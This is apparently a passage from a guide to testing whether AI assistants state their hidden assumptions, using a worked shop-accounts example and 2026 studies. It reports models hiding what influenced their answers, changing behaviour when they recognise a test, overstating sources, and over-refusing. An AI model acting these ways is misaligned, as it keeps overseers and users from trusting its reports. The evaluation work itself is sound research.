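- F1, which combines the two, is 2 × 180 ÷ (240 + 300), or about 0.67.

The assistant left the other 120 assumptions unmarked. If it had asked about some of those gaps instead, the tester should count the questions separately, since a question also exposes the gap. With 300 gaps, chance could move recall by five or six percentage points either way, so another model with a recall of 0.63 wouldn't be clearly better.

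The score depends heavily on what counts as a match. AssumptionMiner's F1 fell from 0.816 to 0.66 when a match required the same decision, not just the same category.

The prompt matters even more. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and admit any gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%. Testing with such a sentence shows whether an assistant can follow it, but doesn't show how the assistant behaves for users who never write one.

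Even with the instruction, both models sometimes overstated the material. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The assistant for the shop would make the same mistake if it read a note that takings "usually" include VAT and reported "your note says the takings include VAT". The tester should therefore also check a sample of the claims the assistant marks as given facts against their sources.

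### Step two: add complete requests

The tester adds 100 requests with nothing important missing. The best ones are copies of the incomplete requests with the details filled in, such as the same spreadsheet with the heading "Takings inc VAT", so that the assistant can't tell from the topic whether something is missing. The assistant attaches a needless mark to 12 of the 100 and asks a needless question about 3.

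Complete requests may be much more common in real use. If 900 of every 1,000 requests are complete, the assistant will add a needless mark to 108 of them. The 100 incomplete requests will produce 160 marks, 120 of them correct. Users will then see 268 marks, of which only 45% are correct, compared with 75% in the first step.

The tester should also check for refusals and wrong answers on the complete requests. In Mohammadi's experiment, the added instruction made the Llama model withhold answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Tong and colleagues compared a model they had trained on incomplete problems with one trained only for correct answers. Both averaged 59.0 on LiveBench, a general test, but the model trained on incomplete problems scored lower on science problems, 53.7 against 56.0.

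### Step three: reverse the assumption

For each of the 180 correctly marked assumptions, the tester repeats the request with an added sentence stating the opposite, such as "The takings exclude VAT". The answer should change to match, in this case from £50,000 to £60,000. It does so for 135 of them. The other 45 marks name an assumption that apparently didn't affect the answer. Only 135 of the 300 planted assumptions, or 45%, are therefore both correctly marked and shown to affect the answer.

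Answers also vary by chance, so the tester should repeat the unaltered request as well. Mohammadi ran models at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. In one case, nine of ten runs agreed, but six days later all three new runs gave the opposite answer. Running both versions several times on the same day keeps the tester from mistaking this drift for an effect of the reversal.

Passing the reversal test doesn't prove that the assistant considered the assumption the first time. It may have considered VAT only when the new sentence mentioned it. In a stricter version, the evaluator keeps the request the same, edits the assistant's working, and lets it continue from there.

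In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) used this method on 12 open models. They inserted an argument for a different answer into each model's reasoning, then checked whether the insertion had any effect and whether the reasoning, explanation and answer stayed consistent. A model was allowed to depart from the inserted argument if it pointed out what was wrong with the argument. Across 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because they were inconsistent. Accuracy did not reliably predict which outputs would pass.

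The inserted arguments contained deliberate errors, so in some of the failures the model may have returned to the right answer without saying so. A mark would still mislead the reader then, because the answer wouldn't depend on the marked premise. The method is also hard to use on closed models, which often treated the inserted reasoning as a message from the user.

A simpler way to check whether a mark is useful is to show someone the marked answer and ask them what the assistant would say if the premise were false. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a 2026 paper, builds such questions by flipping something the original question presupposed. A reader who sees "£50,000, assuming the takings include 20% VAT" should be able to predict £60,000. "Figures may vary depending on VAT treatment" gives the reader much less information for making that prediction.

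### Step four: repeat the test after a handoff and on new tasks

Next, the tester has the assistant summarise its work for a second assistant, which answers the user from the summary alone. If 120 of the 180 correct marks remain after this handoff, recall is 120 ÷ 300 = 0.40. For the 60 assumptions that lost their marks, the tester should record separately how many were left unmarked and how many were presented as given facts, since naming a false source is worse than naming none. The summaries also need some established claims, like LaunderBench's matched controls, so that an assistant can't pass by calling everything an assumption.

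Finally, the tester repeats the first three steps on kinds of task that were absent from training. An assistant trained on shop accounts might be tested on travel bookings or database queries. If recall on these new tasks is 0.35, the assistant has learned more about features of shop accounts, such as VAT headings, than about recognizing assumptions.

Such a drop is plausible. Tong and colleagues trained the same model on each of three sources of incomplete problems and tested it on a benchmark with six kinds of gap. Training on problems that others had made by cutting a link between quantities gave a score of 15 out of 100. A second outside source gave 47, and their own data gave 52. Their own data had an advantage because the same process produced the benchmark, but the 32-point difference between the two outside sources shows that the choice of examples matters a lot. Similarly, in retraction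 experiments by Park and colleagues, training on one task barely helped on others.

Even a large set of tests can miss an important combination of conditions. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of the misconduct in its security incidents. It had never tried a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and was impossible to solve within the permitted scope.

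### What each failure looks like in the numbers

The table compares the assistant with five invented models that fail in different ways. The fifth column counts complete requests that received a needless mark, hedge, question or refusal. The last column gives the share of correct marks whose reversal changed the answer.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Complete requests affected, of 100 | Passed reversal |
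|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 15 | 75% |
| Adds the same five assumptions to every reply | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 100 | 50% |
| Marks trivia | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 80 | 90% |
| Hedges everything | No marks | 0 | 0 | 95 | No marks |
| Refuses too much | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 40 | 90% |
| Writes fluent marks that hide the real assumption | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 5 | 30% |

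The model that adds a stock list of five assumptions to every reply has the best recall, because the list often includes the right one, but it also adds them when the request is complete. The model that marks trivia marks the assumption that amounts are in pounds. The model that hedges everything writes "figures may vary", which doesn't count as a mark because it names no premise. The model that refuses too much has high precision because it answers only the easiest requests.

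The last model is the most dangerous, because its F1 is almost as high as the assistant's and its replies read better. Suppose it copies £50,000 from a sales forecast elsewhere in the spreadsheet and adds "assuming the takings include 20% VAT". The figure is consistent with the mark, but when the user says that the takings exclude VAT, the model still answers £50,000, because it never used the takings to get the figure. It should have marked the assumption it did rely on, that October's sales had matched the forecast.

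A mark can also pass the reversal test and still distract from a bigger problem. For example, a bookshop might take £60,000 including VAT, with 90% of that from zero-rated sales. Its revenue without VAT is £59,000, but an assistant that treats every sale as standard-rated understates it by £9,000. If the assistant marks only an assumption about refunds worth £300, it has found one of the two planted assumptions but only about 3% of the total possible error. Weighting each assumption by the size of its possible error shows that the larger one was missed.

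### Whether a judge can recognise a stated assumption

Developers usually have another model judge whether each of the 240 marks matches a planted assumption. Such judges are reliable when the categories are clearly different. Wen and colleagues used a model to sort agents' replies into asking, assuming and not noticing, and it agreed closely with people on a sample of 192, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.92. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a judge differed from the majority of three people on 4 of 200 decisions about whether an agent had declined to act.

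Judging exactly what a reply claims is harder. Mohammadi's judge at first agreed with the author's labels on 28 of 30 parts, a kappa of 0.89. Mohammadi then added a verdict for answers that were right but included an extra unsupported claim, and agreement on a new sample fell to 18 of 30, a kappa of 0.45. Mohammadi attributed five of the twelve disagreements to errors in the human labels and called four borderline. Clearer rules and a stronger judge raised kappa to 0.61. These samples are tiny and have only one human labeller, but experts also disagree about such questions. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts deciding whether an answer stated a given claim reached only 0.53 on a similar scale.

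High raw agreement can hide poor judging. If only 10 of 100 replies contain a mark, a judge that always reports "no mark" will agree with people 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on a popular set of comparisons between chatbot replies. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, though part of that gap probably arose because their agreement figure excluded ties. A better reason for caution is that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on that benchmark and 20th on another, so a judge's results on one task are weak evidence of how it will perform on the next.

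Changing the judge can also change which model looks better. Mohammadi found that Haiku handled 54% of parts correctly and Llama 44% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same replies, the figures were 30% for Haiku and 32% for Llama.

In the worked example, suppose a person checks the 180 accepted marks and finds that 18 name a different decision from the planted one. Precision then falls to 0.68 and recall to 0.54. The tester should therefore check a sample by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, and repeat the check whenever the judge or its instructions change. Asking the judge a narrow question, such as "Does the reply state that the takings include VAT?", should also help.

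### Whether to trust the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a tester might search it for assumptions that the reply leaves out. The best evidence on how well this reasoning shows what influenced an answer comes from experiments that put hints in the request. A hint given this way is not a working assumption, but the experimenter knows that it changed the answer.

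In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning 39.7% to 89.9% of the time. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers are also much shorter and so have less room for one.

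These rates depend heavily on the counting method. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. The share counted as acknowledging the hint was 74.4% with a keyword search, 82.6% with a combination of keywords and model judges, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The keyword search looked for any mention of the hint, while Sonnet was supposed to judge whether the model had used it as a reason. One model ranked first by the combined method and seventh by Sonnet's. A tester who counts "I've assumed" must likewise decide whether to count every stated assumption or only those the model used, which is why the reversal test is needed.

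Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, found a similar gap between reasoning and replies. They gave models a misleading cue, either a bare assertion of a wrong answer or fabricated evidence for it. Depending on the model and the type of cue, 81% to 98% of reasoning texts mentioned the cue, compared with 7% to 90% of visible replies. Only 13% of GPT-5.4's replies mentioned the bare assertion, and 61% of the replies that omitted it gave the asserted wrong answer. When its replies omitted the fabricated evidence, only 2% gave the wrong answer that the evidence supported.

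The tester should therefore score the reply, which is what the shopkeeper reads. An assumption that appears only in the reasoning is still useful, since it shows that the assistant noticed the gap but failed to report it.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may mark its assumptions more carefully than usual. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that a test may no longer predict real behaviour if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour in response. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested.

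Telling the model that it is in real use doesn't solve the problem. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that such statements did not effectively convince models, which seemed to respond to the style of the prompts instead. Some experiments do the opposite and tell the model it is being tested. One prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells the model that a simulator will use the model's reasoning to predict its answers to altered questions. This is a sensible way to get a full explanation, but the result may not carry over to ordinary requests.

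These studies don't measure the effect on marks, but models do report differently to different audiences. Claude Mythos 5, for example, admitted possible harm about twice as often in a supposedly private note. A tester can look for such an effect by comparing the test with real use. UK AISI used records of its own staff's work with a coding agent to see whether models could tell test scenarios from real ones. The shop assistant's developer could similarly take real requests, with permission, and count the marks in the replies users received. If the assistant averages 1.6 marks per incomplete request in the test but 0.5 on similar real requests, the test scores overestimate how often it marks assumptions in real use.

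### Whether a complete list of assumptions is possible

One objection to the whole procedure is that any request rests on indefinitely many assumptions, such as that nobody forged the spreadsheet, that "October" means the most recent October, and that the shop exists. If no complete list is possible, recall has no proper denominator, and a score of 0.60 depends on which assumptions the tester happened to plant.

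The usual reply is that only material assumptions need to be counted. Wu's definition of an implicit assumption sets a similar limit for code, and Wu's benchmark lists only two to five assumptions per task, with an average of 3.8.

Materiality alone doesn't make the list finite, because even the assumption that a spreadsheet isn't forged is material. The assumption must also have a reasonable chance of being wrong. Under the expected-cost rule, an assumption was worth stating only if that chance exceeded 2.5%. If errors are independent, an answer that rests on n such assumptions has at most a 0.975ⁿ chance of having them all right, so an answer with at least an even chance can rest on no more than 27. The exact limit depends on invented costs, and it could be higher for assumptions that tend to fail together. But a useful answer can't rest on an unlimited number of independent, doubtful assumptions.

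Even if the list of assumptions is finite, the tester may not find them all. Some of the 60 marks that matched nothing in the worked example may name real assumptions that the tester overlooked. If reviewers accept 20 of them, precision rises from 0.75 to 0.83. Recall can be too high, because assumptions that neither the tester nor the assistant noticed don't count against it. Testers can therefore compare two models on the same planted gaps, but they can't certify that the list in any particular reply is complete.

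Two reviewers can estimate how many assumptions the list is missing. Suppose they separately read the same real replies. One finds 40 material silent assumptions, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40, so the second reviewer's 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 60. Together they found 50, so about 10 are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to notice the obvious assumptions and miss the same subtle ones.
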